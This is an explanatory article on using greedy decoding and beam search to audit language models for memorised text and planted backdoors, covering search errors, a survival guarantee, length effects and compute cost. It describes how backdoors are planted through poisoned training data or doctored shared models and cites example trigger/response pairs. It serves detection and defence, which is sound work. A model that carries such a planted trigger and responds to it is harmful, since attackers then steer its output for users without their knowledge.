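# Greedy decoding versus beam search for finding unusual high-likelihood continuations in language models

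## What is an unusual high-likelihood continuation, and why search for one?

Greedy decoding and beam search are two procedures for producing text from a language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT. Both build text step by step, favouring continuations to which the model assigns high probability. Engineers normally use them to generate translations or answers. An auditor, someone who inspects a model for hidden content, can also use them to start the model from many different points and look for text that it then produces with abnormally high probability. The auditor does not know this text beforehand. It may be a passage memorised from the training data or part of a backdoor, which is behaviour that someone planted in training and that appears only when a particular phrase is in the input. The two procedures differ in how many possible texts they track at once,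 which affects what they find and how much computation they need.

### Tokens, probabilities and likelihood

A language model handles text as a series of tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. *Large Language Models*, a textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary cut down to four words. Logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". After "all" is added to the text, the model computes new probabilities, and the probability of "the" is now 0.77.

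A continuation is the sequence of tokens that a model produces after a given start. Its likelihood is the probability that the model gives to the whole sequence, and the chain rule of probability makes this a product, in which each token's probability depends on everything before it:

P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ | start) = P(w₁ | start) × P(w₂ | start, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | start, w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

In the textbook's example, the continuation "all the" has a likelihood of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The mode is the most probable complete continuation under the model.

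Each probability is at most 1, so multiplying by another one never increases the product, and for long texts the product becomes too small for a computer to store. A passage of 650 tokens at 0.3 each has a likelihood of about 10⁻³⁴⁰, which ordinary floating-point arithmetic rounds to zero. Programs therefore add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *N-gram Language Models*. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and a larger number always has a larger logarithm, so the ranking of continuations stays the same. Scores closer to zero mean more probable text. "All the" scores −0.82 plus −0.26, or −1.08.

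### What counts as unusual

In *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025) searched for continuations of up to 16 tokens ("Trojan" is another word for a backdoor). Because token probabilities multiply, a 16-token continuation has a likelihood of about 0.44 if each token has probability 0.95, but about 4 in a billion if each has probability 0.3, a hundred-million-fold difference. Yet 0.3 is a high probability for one token among tens of thousands of candidates, and a text made of such tokens would read naturally.

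Ordinary writing mixes highly predictable tokens, such as the second half of a long word, with open choices where dozens of tokens would fit. A continuation's likelihood is the product of its token probabilities, so a handful of open choices is enough to make it low. An unusual high-likelihood continuation lacks these open choices, and once it is under way, the model assigns a high probability to nearly every next token. Few such continuations can exist for any one start, because the likelihoods of all 16-token continuations of that start add up to 1. At most two of them can reach 0.44, and at most ten can reach 0.1.

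Likelihood is hard to use as a measure because it depends on length. A hundred tokens with probability 0.95 each have a joint probability of only 0.006. A short planted phrase also scores low if the search continues past its end. Eight tokens at 0.99 followed by eight ordinary ones at 0.3 give about 0.00006, although the first half of the sequence is nearly certain. An auditor who does not know how long the hidden text is cannot correct for this in advance. Bhasin and colleagues found the likelihood of the whole sequence unreliable for this reason, and scored the longest unbroken run of near-certain tokens instead.

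A continuation can be very likely without being suspicious. Of the 10,672 passages from Project Gutenberg books tested in *Apertus* (2025), a report on an open language model, the 22 that the model reproduced most closely all came from canonical works such as Shakespeare's plays, the US Constitution and the Bible. It is not surprising that a model can recite such well-known texts. "Unusual" therefore implies a comparison with what is ordinary, and one way to make it is to use the probabilities from a reference model, which is a model believed to be clean.

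### The two kinds of hidden text

A backdoor consists of a trigger, the input text that activates it, and a target response, the output it produces. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) likens the result to a conditional instruction to do what the attacker chose whenever a certain phrase appears. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) formally describes a backdoored model as having one probability distribution over outputs when the trigger is in the input and a different, baseline distribution when it is not.

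The models that Bhasin and colleagues examined show how arbitrary the pairing of trigger and response can be. In one, the trigger "Ice formations in the Titlis glacier cave" produces the response "The area is a suburb of Metropolitan Detroit". Another pair joins "It is produced in the liver" to the name of an American football player. Nobody would guess these pairs, and routine testing would not expose them either. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) reports that an attack can succeed with tiny amounts of poisoned training data and without reducing the model's accuracy on clean prompts. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe how an attacker might upload a doctored model to a public repository, or place documents on the web where other people's training runs will pick them up. They add that the high cost of training encourages people to reuse shared models, so one compromised model can reach many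 users.

Language models usually memorise text without anyone intending it. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) uses "memorization" to mean the encoding of specific training sequences in a model such that it assigns very high probability to them. In one of the paper's examples, the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 1 receives the opening of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. Under the sampling scheme studied, it continues with the exact original wording with probability 0.14, or about one time in seven. Memorised text can also be somebody's personal details, or the questions of a test on which the model's developers later report a score.

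### How repetition makes text nearly certain

Both kinds of hidden text have high probability because of how the model is trained. At each position in a training text, the model receives the true preceding tokens and assigns a probability p to the true next token. The loss at that position is −log p, and training adjusts the model to lower the average loss. The loss is 1.20 when p is 0.3, 0.05 when p is 0.95, and zero only when p is 1.

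A large body of text contains many different continuations for most openings. Raising the probability of one lowers the probability of others, so average loss is lowest when the model spreads probability across all of them. But when a passage recurs word for word, only one continuation fits at each position once enough of the passage has appeared to identify it, and training on each repetition moves that continuation's probability closer to 1. The same happens with a backdoor that has a fixed response, because the poisoned examples repeatedly pair the same trigger with the same words.

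This certainty depends on the preceding text. A model may assign "glacier" a probability close to 1 after "Ice formations in the Titlis", even though "Ice" is an improbable way to open a text. The hidden sequence therefore doesn't appear in normal use and becomes likely only once its opening words are present. If the model was trained to predict the trigger as well as the response, it can also complete the trigger by itself and continue into the response, which gives an auditor a chance of finding both without knowing either.

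Research on memorisation confirms that repetition matters. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) found that the rate at which models regenerated a training sequence rose faster than its number of copies, and that models hardly ever regenerated sequences without duplicates. According to the survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), a sequence present ten times is generated about 1,000 times as often as one present once. These counts don't isolate the effect of repetition, because a sentence that people repeat often may also be simple and easy for any model to predict. In *Hubble* (2025), Wei, Godbole and colleagues addressed this by randomly choosing which texts to insert into the training data and how often, from no copies to 256. Repetition still increased memorisation, but the effect depended on the size of the whole training set,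 so a model memorises a password that appears once in a small training set more strongly than the same password appearing once in a larger one.

The evidence is more direct for backdoors. Bhasin and colleagues report token probabilities very close to 1.0 along planted sequences, though weaker for some triggers than for others. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples, including the trigger. They also found that a trigger with a fixed response makes the model's output nearly deterministic, while one that makes the model write insecure code has a weaker effect. Decoding can therefore find hidden text only when its wording is more or less fixed.

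### Why nobody can check every sequence

With unlimited computing power the auditor would have the model score every possible sequence and read the top of the list. For a vocabulary of V tokens and sequences of up to S tokens, the number to score is

V + V² + … + Vˢ

and the last term makes up nearly all of it. Llama 1 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. At a length of 16 that gives 32,000¹⁶ sequences, or about 10⁷². A machine that scored a trillion sequences a second would need about 10⁶⁰ seconds, and the universe is some 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Later models make matters worse: the 128,000-token vocabulary of Llama 3 brings the count to about 10⁸².

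Researchers who look for backdoors in image classifiers can avoid this problem by adjusting the input in small steps, following the gradient (the direction in which a small change has most effect), until the malicious behaviour appears. Text can't be adjusted this way because there is nothing halfway between two tokens. Bhasin and colleagues point out that these methods also require the model's weights (the internal numbers set during training) and some prior knowledge of the target behaviour.

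Decoding uses the model's own probabilities to guide the search. The auditor picks a start token, lets the model continue from it, records how probable the result was, and repeats this with the next start token. Greedy decoding takes the single most probable next token at every step. Beam search keeps the B most probable partial continuations at every step and drops the rest, where B is a fixed number called the beam width. Greedy decoding is beam search with B = 1. Sampling, the usual method in chat assistants, draws each next token at random according to the model's probabilities. A continuation with a likelihood of 0.44 therefore appears in nearly half of all samples from the right start token, while one with a likelihood of 4 in a billion almost never appears.

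### What the auditor needs, and how to score the result

To run either search, the auditor needs the model's output probabilities and its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. The auditor doesn't need weights or gradients, whereas the scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues requires the model files. Anyone who has downloaded a model can read its output probabilities, and some commercial providers also return them through their APIs. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) lists OpenAI, Google's Gemini and DeepSeek among these providers.

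Whether such an interface is sufficient depends on how many candidate tokens it returns and how much of the input the auditor controls. Greedy decoding uses only the top token and its probability, while beam search may need up to B candidates for each partial continuation. The auditor must also control where the text begins, but a chat product typically places a system prompt (a block of standing instructions) before the user's text.

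Researchers compare detectors by running them on models known to be backdoored or clean. The detector gives each model a suspicion score. Researchers often summarize the results with ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing yields 0.5, and a detector that scores every backdoored model above every clean one gets 1.0. ROC-AUC is coarse when the test set is small. Bhasin and colleagues tested on six models of each kind, which makes 36 pairs, so a single pair in the wrong order lowers the result from 1.0 to 0.97. ROC-AUC also measures only ranking, so an auditor with only one suspect model still has to decide what score is high enough to flag it as backdoored.

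## How do the two searches work, and what can each miss?

Both searches begin with the start token and any text the auditor places before it. Greedy decoding then repeatedly appends the most probable next token and runs the model again on the lengthened text. It stops when the most probable token is the end-of-sequence token, which marks the end of a text, or when the continuation reaches a maximum length the auditor chose. No step is random, so the same model and input give the same continuation every time.

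Beam search runs this cycle on several partial continuations at once. Cooper and colleagues divide each step into three parts:

1. The model computes next-token probabilities for every partial continuation in the beam, which is the set that the search has kept so far.
2. The program extends each partial continuation with every token in the vocabulary and adds the new token's log probability to the running score. With B partial continuations and V tokens, this gives up to B × V candidates.
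3. The program ranks all the candidates together, keeps the B with the highest scores and prunes the rest for good.

The program can skip most of the candidates in part 2. The ranking keeps at most B extensions of any one partial continuation, so the program only has to consider the top B tokens for each. *A Non-monotonic Self-terminating Language Model* (2022) formally defines the search this way, with B × B candidates per step. After the last step, the search returns up to B continuations, and an auditor can read all of them.

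Beam search with B = 1 is greedy decoding. If B were larger than the number of possible partial continuations, the search would never prune anything and would always find the mode. At any width in between, it ranks partial continuations without accounting for how probable the following tokens will be, which causes every miss in the examples below.

### Three small trees

Suppose the model offers two tokens after the start, X with probability 0.55 and Y with probability 0.45. X leads into ordinary text, where the best next token has probability 0.3 at each of two further steps. Y leads into text where the best next token has probability 0.95 at both steps. Greedy decoding takes X and returns a continuation with probability 0.55 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.05. Beam search with width 2 keeps both tokens. After the second step, the best continuation through Y has probability 0.43 and the best through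 X has 0.17. After the third step, these fall to 0.41 and 0.05, so beam search returns the continuation through Y, which is about eight times as probable as the greedy one. Greedy decoding has made a search error, which means it returned a continuation less probable than the mode, the most probable one.

Beam search can make the same mistake if the beam is too narrow. Suppose the first token can be X, Y or Z, with probabilities 0.40, 0.34 and 0.26. After X or Y, the best next token has probability 0.5 at each of two further steps. After Z, each next token has probability 1, so the likelihood of the continuation stays at 0.26. A beam of width 2 drops Z at the first step and returns a continuation with likelihood 0.40 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.10. A beam of width 3 keeps Z and returns the continuation with likelihood 0.26. Z would have ranked first at the second step, with 0.26 against 0.20 for the best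 continuation through X, but the narrower search had already discarded it.

A wider beam helps in these two examples, but it can also hurt. In the next tree, X has probability 0.40, Y has 0.35, and the remaining 0.25 is spread thinly over many other tokens. After X, the best next token has probability 0.3 and the one after that is certain, for a total of 0.12. After Y, two tokens have probabilities 0.49 and 0.45, but no token after them has a probability above 0.1. Greedy decoding follows X and reaches 0.12, while a beam of width 2 drops X at the second step to keep the two continuations of Y, and ends with a total below 0.02.

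| Step | Width 1 keeps | Width 2 keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | X (0.40) | X (0.40) and Y (0.35) |
| 2 | the best extension of X (0.12) | two extensions of Y (0.17 and 0.16) |
| 3 | the same text, continued (0.12) | an extension of Y (at most 0.017) |

At the second step, the two extensions of Y fill the width-2 beam and push out the text that greedy decoding would have followed. Beam search therefore uses more computation than greedy decoding but returns a continuation at most one-seventh as probable. A beam of width 3 has room for all three partial continuations and again returns the one with probability 0.12.

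Computer scientists have studied this behaviour in puzzles and planning problems. Lemons, Linares López and colleagues (2022), in *Beam Search*, give a similar example, in which width 2 finds a worse solution than width 1. They call candidates that look good at first but push better ones out of the beam "cuckoo nodes", after the chick that pushes other eggs out of a nest. On 100 instances of the 15-puzzle, a sliding-tile game, an average of 30% of the widths from 30 to 1,000 gave a worse solution than the width just below. This shows that the effect can be common, but the figure doesn't carry over to language models, because the puzzle solver's ranking includes an estimate of the moves still to come and a likelihood doesn't.

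Lemons and colleagues remove the problem by giving the beam numbered slots. At each step, only extensions of the partial continuation in slot 1 may fill slot 1, only extensions from slots 1 and 2 may fill slot 2, and so on. Adding a slot therefore never changes the contents of the earlier ones. In a language model, slot 1 would always hold the greedy continuation, and in the tree above a slotted beam of width 2 would return 0.12. However, the search must sometimes pass over a higher-scoring candidate because it came from a later slot. An auditor can get some of this protection more simply by running greedy decoding alongside the beam and keeping the better result.

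Another remedy is to look further ahead before pruning. *On the Depth between Beam Search and Exhaustive Search for Text Generation* (2023) describes a beam search that ranks each candidate by its current score plus the best score reachable within the next d steps. One step of lookahead would be enough in all three trees. In the last one, the extension of X would rank at 0.12 × 1.0 = 0.12, and the better extension of Y at no more than 0.17 × 0.1 = 0.017. However, the program has to run the model on candidates before it can discard them, and lookahead doesn't help when the near-certain text begins more than d steps away.

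### A likelihood high enough to guarantee survival

Beam search can miss the mode, but with beam width B, any continuation whose likelihood exceeds 1/(B+1) always stays in the beam until the search ends. Cooper and colleagues prove this for a version of beam search that considers only the model's top-ranked tokens, and the same argument applies to the full vocabulary.

The proof needs two facts. First, every prefix of a continuation is at least as probable as the whole, because adding tokens never raises the likelihood. If the whole continuation has a likelihood above 1/(B+1), so does each of its prefixes. Second, the probabilities of all prefixes of the same length add up to at most 1, because each text has only one prefix of a given length.

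Suppose the search prunes such a prefix at some step. Then at least B other candidates of the same length score at least as high, so each of them also has a probability above 1/(B+1). Together with the pruned prefix, B of these candidates make B+1 different prefixes, whose total probability is greater than (B+1) × 1/(B+1) = 1. This contradicts the second fact, so the search can't have pruned the prefix.

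The threshold is 1/2 for greedy decoding, 1/3 for beam search at width 2, about 4.8% at width 20 and about 3% at width 32. In the first tree, the text through Y has a likelihood of 0.41, which is above the threshold for width 2 but below the one for greedy decoding. In the second, the text through Z has a likelihood of 0.26, which is between the thresholds for widths 2 and 3. In the third, a beam of width 8 or more cannot lose the continuation with likelihood 0.12.

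Below the threshold, a sequence may still be likely to survive, but it isn't guaranteed to. Its survival depends on how many rivals score higher at each step, which can't be determined from its likelihood alone. For example, a sequence of 16 tokens with probability 0.95 each has a likelihood of 0.44, which is too low for the greedy guarantee. Greedy decoding still finds it, because a token with more than half the probability is always the top choice. A sequence whose first token has probability 0.49 and whose later tokens each have probability 1 has a higher likelihood, but greedy decoding misses it if another first token has probability 0.51.

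Beam search often returns text with a likelihood far below 4.8%, the threshold above which a continuation is guaranteed to survive at width 20. For most of the memorised passages that Cooper and colleagues count as extractable, no single continuation reached that threshold, and those that survived often had likelihoods closer to 0.1%. Extending the guarantee to such text would require assumptions about how the model spreads its probability. Cooper and colleagues also count how often a memorised passage can depart from the top-ranked tokens, but this argument makes survival plausible without proving it.

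### Improbable openings followed by near-certain text

The worst case for either search is a hidden sequence with an improbable token near its start and near-certain tokens after it. The search compares the sequence with its rivals just after the improbable token, when its score is lowest relative to theirs. Over the next few steps, the rivals reach positions where many tokens are plausible and lose most of their probability, while the hidden sequence loses almost none. If it is still in the beam by then, it becomes the highest-scoring candidate.

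An improbable token late in the sequence is just as likely to cause pruning, but the auditor can still see the run of near-certain tokens before it in the search record. If the improbable token is at the start, the whole sequence stays hidden. Hidden sequences also tend to have their improbable tokens at the start, where there is too little context for the model to predict the passage. This is one reason to try many start tokens. If the auditor begins from the first token of the hidden sequence, its low probability doesn't count against the sequence, though an improbable second token can still cause pruning.

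In *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018) measured how often a translation model copies the source sentence instead of translating it. In two standard training datasets, between 1.1% and 2.0% of the target sentences were largely copies of the source, and their English–French model learned to copy as well. The model gave the source's first word a very low probability of starting the output, roughly equal to the share of copies in the training data. But once it had copied three tokens, it continued copying almost deterministically. The share of outputs that were copies rose from 2.6% with greedy decoding to 2.9% at beam width 5, 3.2% at width 10 and 3.5% at width 20, because a wider beam more often kept the improbable first word.

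They then trained models on clean English–German data to which they had deliberately added copies. With copies in 1% of the training pairs, BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations, fell by 3.3 points at width 20. With 10%, the score fell by more than half at every width tested except greedy decoding. This is a reason to use a narrow beam for translation, but it also supports using a wide one for auditing, since a small amount of planted data produced a behaviour that wider beams brought out and greedy decoding largely missed. Copies are only loosely comparable to a backdoor, because a copy differs for every input whereas a planted response can be a fixed string. The guarantee also helps little with openings this rare. If the first token has probability 0.015, the continuation is guaranteed to survive only at width 66 or more, even when the text after that token is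 certain.

Cohen and Beck (2019), in *Empirical Analysis of Beam Search Performance Degradation in Neural Sequence Models*, found that as they widened the beam, the winning sequences more often had very improbable tokens early on, followed by more probable ones. This happened in translation, summarisation and image captioning. They measured each departure from the greedy choice as the difference in log probability between the top token and the chosen one. In one of their examples, the French word "comment" has three possible successors, "vas" with a log probability of −0.69, "est" with −0.92 and "venu" with −2.99. The gap is 0.23 for "est" and 2.30 for "venu", so "venu" is a tenth as probable as "vas".

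One way to stop wide beams from producing worse text is to forbid any token whose rank is too low or whose natural log-probability is too far below the top token's. This rule would be harmful in an audit because it could block the search from reaching a hidden sequence. With a log-probability limit of 2, the search could never enter the sequence through a token less than about one-seventh as probable as the top one, however wide the beam.

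One large departure from the most likely token can lower a sequence's likelihood as much as many small ones. *Discovering Hidden Algebraic Structures via Transformers with Rank-Aware Beam GRPO* (2025), which studies models that write polynomial expressions, calculates that choosing a token with probability 0.1 over one with 0.9 is equivalent to about 11 choices of 0.45 over 0.55. These models usually give one number or operator a high probability, but they give plus and minus signs nearly equal probabilities. The paper concludes that a beam of about 30 can cover most viable combinations of signs in an expression with fewer than ten. This seems optimistic, because nine signs have 512 combinations and a beam of width 32 can hold every combination of only five.

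When a hidden text has several wordings that are about equally likely, the beam may therefore return some and lose others, but an auditor needs only one. The greater danger is that variants of one harmless opening fill the beam, as the two extensions of Y did in the third tree. Cooper and colleagues welcome this crowding because they already know which passage they are looking for and want its close variants. An auditor who doesn't know the text has more reason to worry about the other openings this crowding displaces.

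### Where a continuation ends

The continuations so far have all had the same length, but the end-of-sequence token lets some finish early. The likelihood of a finished continuation stays fixed, while each further token lowers the likelihood of the others. If the model gives the end-of-sequence token a probability of 0.02 as the first token, the empty continuation is more likely than one with 16 tokens at 0.75 each, which has a likelihood of about 0.01. Finishing early has a similar effect to following an improbable opening with certain text, because in both cases the likelihood stops falling.

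The tutorial *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (2017) explains that wider beams favour short outputs because they are more likely to keep such an early ending. *Multi-Sentence Resampling* (2021) compared outputs at beam widths 5 and 400 in translation and speech recognition. The smallest group of cases, in which the end-of-sequence token cut off a reasonable long output, contributed most to the fall in quality. In the translation data, the width-5 outputs in this group averaged 53.8 tokens, compared with 24.5 for the whole test set. Longer text loses more likelihood as tokens are added, so an early ending is more likely to score higher.

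Programs also differ in when they stop. In *A Non-monotonic Self-terminating Language Model*, beam search continues until the beam holds B finished sequences and then returns the one with the highest score. The version in *On the Depth between Beam Search and Exhaustive Search for Text Generation* runs for a fixed number of steps. Cooper and colleagues also fix the length, and they remove any candidate that ends early.

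Fixing the length prevents short outputs from ranking higher just because they are short, but it can hide a short planted phrase. Suppose the phrase takes eight tokens and the model then gives the end-of-sequence token a probability of 0.99. If the program forbids that token, all extensions of the phrase share the remaining 0.01, and the phrase will probably drop out of the beam as soon as it is complete. Auditors should record finished candidates when they remove them, as Cooper and colleagues do.

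Length normalisation is a different correction. It divides the log-likelihood of a continuation by its number of tokens n:

normalised score = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

This is the average log probability per token, and it gives the same ranking as the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The choice of rule can change which continuation ranks first. In the following example, the search has kept three continuations. The first two finish with an end-of-sequence token, which counts towards their length.

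| Continuation | Likelihood | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens at 0.5, finished | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 8 tokens at 0.8, finished | 0.17 | −0.22 |
| 16 tokens at 0.75 | 0.01 | −0.29 |

Ranking by likelihood selects the 2-token continuation, and ranking by length-normalised likelihood selects the 8-token one. A search with a fixed length of 16 that discards finished candidates returns the 16-token continuation, although it has the lowest likelihood of the three.

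In translation, length normalisation recovers much of the quality lost with wide beams. *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) reports a system that lost more than 20 BLEU points when the beam width rose from 10 to 1,000, and normalisation recovered most of the loss. *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018) reports a 0.9-point gain from changing only the stopping rule in a search that already used normalised scores.

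Length normalisation doesn't stop beam search from pruning continuations with improbable openings. All unfinished candidates at a given step have the same length, so dividing their scores by that length leaves their order unchanged, and the search prunes the same ones. If the search ranks finished and unfinished candidates together by normalised score, the 1/(B+1) guarantee no longer holds, because its proof assumes a ranking by likelihood.

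A hidden sequence can have an ordinary average token probability even when the search keeps it. One token at probability 0.01 followed by 15 at 0.99 has a likelihood of 0.009 and a geometric mean of 0.74 per token. Sixteen tokens at 0.75 have a likelihood of 0.010 and a geometric mean of 0.75. Both measures are almost the same for the two sequences, although only the first contains a run of 15 nearly certain tokens. Bhasin and colleagues used the length of the longest such run as their score, which distinguishes the two.

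## What does each search cost as beam width, vocabulary and length grow?

Running the model takes nearly all the computation. Finding the longest run of near-certain tokens adds almost none, because the search has already computed the probabilities. Bhasin and colleagues put the computation at O(VL) for one greedy continuation and O(BVL) for one beam search, where V is the vocabulary size, L is the length of the continuation in tokens and B is the beam width. The O means that the computation grows in proportion to the expression in brackets. Greedy decoding takes L steps and scores V tokens at each one. Beam search does the same for B partial continuations.

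An audit repeats the search from N start tokens, so the total for beam search is O(NBVL). Greedy decoding also uses C context tokens, common tokens that the auditor places before the start token to help steer the search onto a hidden sequence. With one run for every pair of start and context tokens, its total is O(NCVL). The paper omits the C from this total, apparently by mistake, since it defines C in the same sentence. The printed formula implies that beam search takes B times as much computation as greedy decoding, but the correct ratio is B/C.

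### Counting model evaluations

A model evaluation is one run of the model on one partial continuation, which gives the probabilities for the next token. In their best-performing set-ups, Bhasin and colleagues decoded 16 tokens from each of 600 start tokens. Greedy decoding used 4 context tokens, and beam search used a width of 32 and no context tokens.

- Greedy decoding: 600 × 4 × 16 = 38,400 evaluations
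- Beam search: 600 × 32 × 16 = 307,200 evaluations

Beam search therefore needs about 8 times as many evaluations as greedy decoding. The ratio is closer to 7.5 because the first step has only one partial continuation to evaluate. Each beam search takes 1 + 15 × 32 = 481 evaluations, for a total of 288,600.

The number of start tokens and the length cancel out of the two products, so the ratio of beam search evaluations to greedy evaluations is B/C, here 32/4. With the 3 to 5 context tokens that Bhasin and colleagues recommend, the ratio is between about 11 and 6. At 32 context tokens the two searches need the same number of evaluations, and beyond that beam search needs fewer. If the auditor doesn't know which context tokens will work and tries all 600 start tokens as context, greedy decoding needs 600 × 600 × 16 = 5.76 million evaluations, almost 19 times as many as beam search. This is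 the quadratic growth that Bhasin and colleagues warn of when the set of contexts expands.

A beam of width 32 takes as much compute as 32 greedy runs, but it follows 32 paths from one opening, while the greedy runs each follow one path from a different opening. Widening the beam from 32 to 64 doubles the number of evaluations and halves the likelihood above which a continuation is certain to survive, from 3% to 1.5%.

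Checking the results takes additional compute. Bhasin and colleagues rerun flagged candidates with altered wording, and one of their experiments used 10 alterations in each of 5 contexts. If each of those 50 runs produces 16 tokens, checking one candidate takes 800 evaluations, and checking 48 candidates takes as many as the whole greedy search. A search that flags many harmless sequences can therefore require a lot of compute overall, even if the search itself requires little.

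### Why vocabulary size matters less than the formulas suggest

Doubling the vocabulary size V doubles the number of scores at each step, as the formulas predict, but it doesn't double the computing time. Most of a model evaluation takes place in layers that process the text, and their computing time doesn't depend on V. Only the output layer, which turns their result into one score per token, takes longer as V grows.

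In Llama 2 7B, the Meta model that Bhasin and colleagues tested, the layers before the output perform about 6.5 billion multiplications per token. The output layer multiplies a vector of 4,096 numbers by a table with 32,000 columns, one for each token in the vocabulary. This takes 131 million multiplications, or about 2% of the total. Doubling the vocabulary would therefore add about 2% to the multiplications per token. Even with Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the output layer would account for only about 7.5% of the total.

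Beam search must also rank its candidates. *Best-First Beam Search* (Meister, Vieira and Cotterell, 2020) gives beam search's running time as O(LBV log B), where the factor log B comes from keeping the B best candidates in order. In the paper's translation and summarisation experiments, the model took more than 99% of the computing time on average, so ranking added little to the total.

Vocabulary size has a much larger effect when the auditor starts a search from every token, because N then equals V. The table shows how the number of evaluations grows for continuations of 16 tokens. The times are for Llama 2 7B, at about 13 billion operations per evaluation, on a processor that sustains 100 trillion operations per second.

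| Search | Evaluations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, 600 start tokens, 4 contexts | 38,400 | 5 seconds |
| Beam width 32, 600 start tokens | 307,200 | 41 seconds |
| Greedy, 32,000 start tokens, 4 contexts | 2.0 million | 4.5 minutes |
| Greedy, 600 start tokens, 600 contexts | 5.8 million | 13 minutes |
| Beam width 32, 32,000 start tokens | 16.4 million | 36 minutes |
| Greedy, every pair of tokens | 16.4 billion | 25 days |

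Bhasin and colleagues consider it essential to reduce the set of start tokens. Their filter compares the suspect model with a clean one, which takes a single evaluation of each and removes 98% of the vocabulary. On these figures, an auditor with a model of this size could try every token in the vocabulary, and only the search over all pairs would take more compute than most have. The times are underestimates, because real programs rarely keep a processor fully busy. A larger set of start tokens also produces more candidates to check. But a filter can discard the token that leads to the hidden text, so an auditor with enough compute for a full search has a good reason to run one.

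### What longer continuations cost

Each extra token requires one more model evaluation per partial continuation. When the model processes a token, its attention mechanism uses information from all the preceding tokens. A key-value cache stores this information, so the model processes only the newest token at each step. Without the cache, a 16-token continuation would require the model to process 1 + 2 + … + 16 = 136 tokens, and a 1,000-token one would require about 500,000.

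The formulas omit a term that is quadratic in length. This term remains even with a cache, because attention compares each new token with every earlier one. In Llama 2 7B, these comparisons add about 4% to the arithmetic for an evaluation at position 1,000 and don't equal the rest of the arithmetic until around position 25,000. Computing time is therefore close to proportional to L for the lengths that matter here.

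Memory becomes a problem much sooner. For each token, the cache of Llama 2 7B holds two vectors of 4,096 numbers in each of 32 layers. At 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per number, this comes to

2 × 4,096 × 32 × 2 = 524,288 bytes,

or about 0.5 MB. If every partial continuation has its own cache, the total grows with B × L.

| Length | Greedy decoding | Beam width 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 tokens | 8 MB | 0.27 GB |
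| 1,000 tokens | 0.5 GB | 16.8 GB |

The model's weights take about 13.5 GB at the same precision. At 16 tokens the cache is much smaller than the weights, but at 1,000 tokens and width 32 it is larger. A graphics processor (GPU) with 24 GB of memory could run greedy decoding at 1,000 tokens, but not beam search at width 32.

Long prompts cause a separate peak in memory use. Chan, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Beam Search for Large Language Models Using Trie-Based Decoding*, explain that a conventional program first copies the prompt B times and computes a score for every vocabulary token at every position. With 15 copies of a 4,133-token prompt and a vocabulary of 32,064, those scores alone take about 4 GB at 16 bits each. This peak may affect an auditor who tests for memorised text with long opening passages, but not one who starts from a single token.

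### Why 32 beams don't take 32 times as long

To produce one token, a GPU has to read all the model's weights from memory, and it uses each weight for only one multiplication and one addition. Reading takes longer than calculating, so the arithmetic units are idle most of the time. If the GPU evaluates several partial continuations in a batch, it reads the weights once for all of them, and the extra arithmetic adds almost no time until the units are fully occupied. Batching saves less time on long texts, because the GPU must also read a separate cache for each continuation.

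Chan and colleagues measured both effects with Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model. On programming problems with prompts averaging 181 tokens, greedy decoding produced 9.11 tokens per second and conventional beam search of width 15 produced 6.13, so following 15 paths took only about 1.5 times as long as following one. On meeting transcripts averaging 4,133 tokens, a narrower beam of width 9 took three times as long as greedy decoding.

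These timings compare one greedy continuation with one beam search, so they understate how much slower beam search is in an audit. An auditor has thousands of independent greedy continuations to run, and these can be batched too. With the settings of Bhasin and colleagues, 2,400 greedy runs in batches of 32 take 75 × 16 = 1,200 steps on the GPU. Six hundred beam searches, each filling a batch of 32, take 9,600 steps, which is again eight times as many. Batching makes beam search practical, but even larger batches, which run several beam searches at once, speed up both methods and leave the ratio unchanged.

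### Skipping evaluations that can't change the result

Standard beam search evaluates B partial continuations at every length, including some that are already far less probable than the best one. Meister and colleagues avoid part of this work with best-first beam search, which always extends the most probable partial continuation, whatever its length. Once it has extended B partial continuations of a given length, it drops all shorter candidates. Since adding tokens never raises a likelihood, the first complete continuation to rank highest must be the one that standard beam search would return, so the search can stop.

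In the first of the three small trees, greedy decoding follows X and misses the more probable text through Y. Standard beam search with width 2 evaluates the start, both first tokens and one continuation of each, for a total of five evaluations. Best-first search needs only four because, after it extends X once, its best candidate through X has a probability of 0.17, and it completes the text through Y, with a probability of 0.41, before extending that candidate.

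Meister and colleagues prove that the method returns the same B continuations as standard beam search and never evaluates more partial continuations. In German–English translation, it reduced the average number of evaluations per sentence from 229 to 169 at width 10 and from 9,770 to 1,168 at width 500. The saving at width 500 is probably partly due to bad translations. Wide beams tend to favour short outputs, which a best-first search reaches early, and the BLEU score at that width was only 7.9, compared with 35.4 at width 10.

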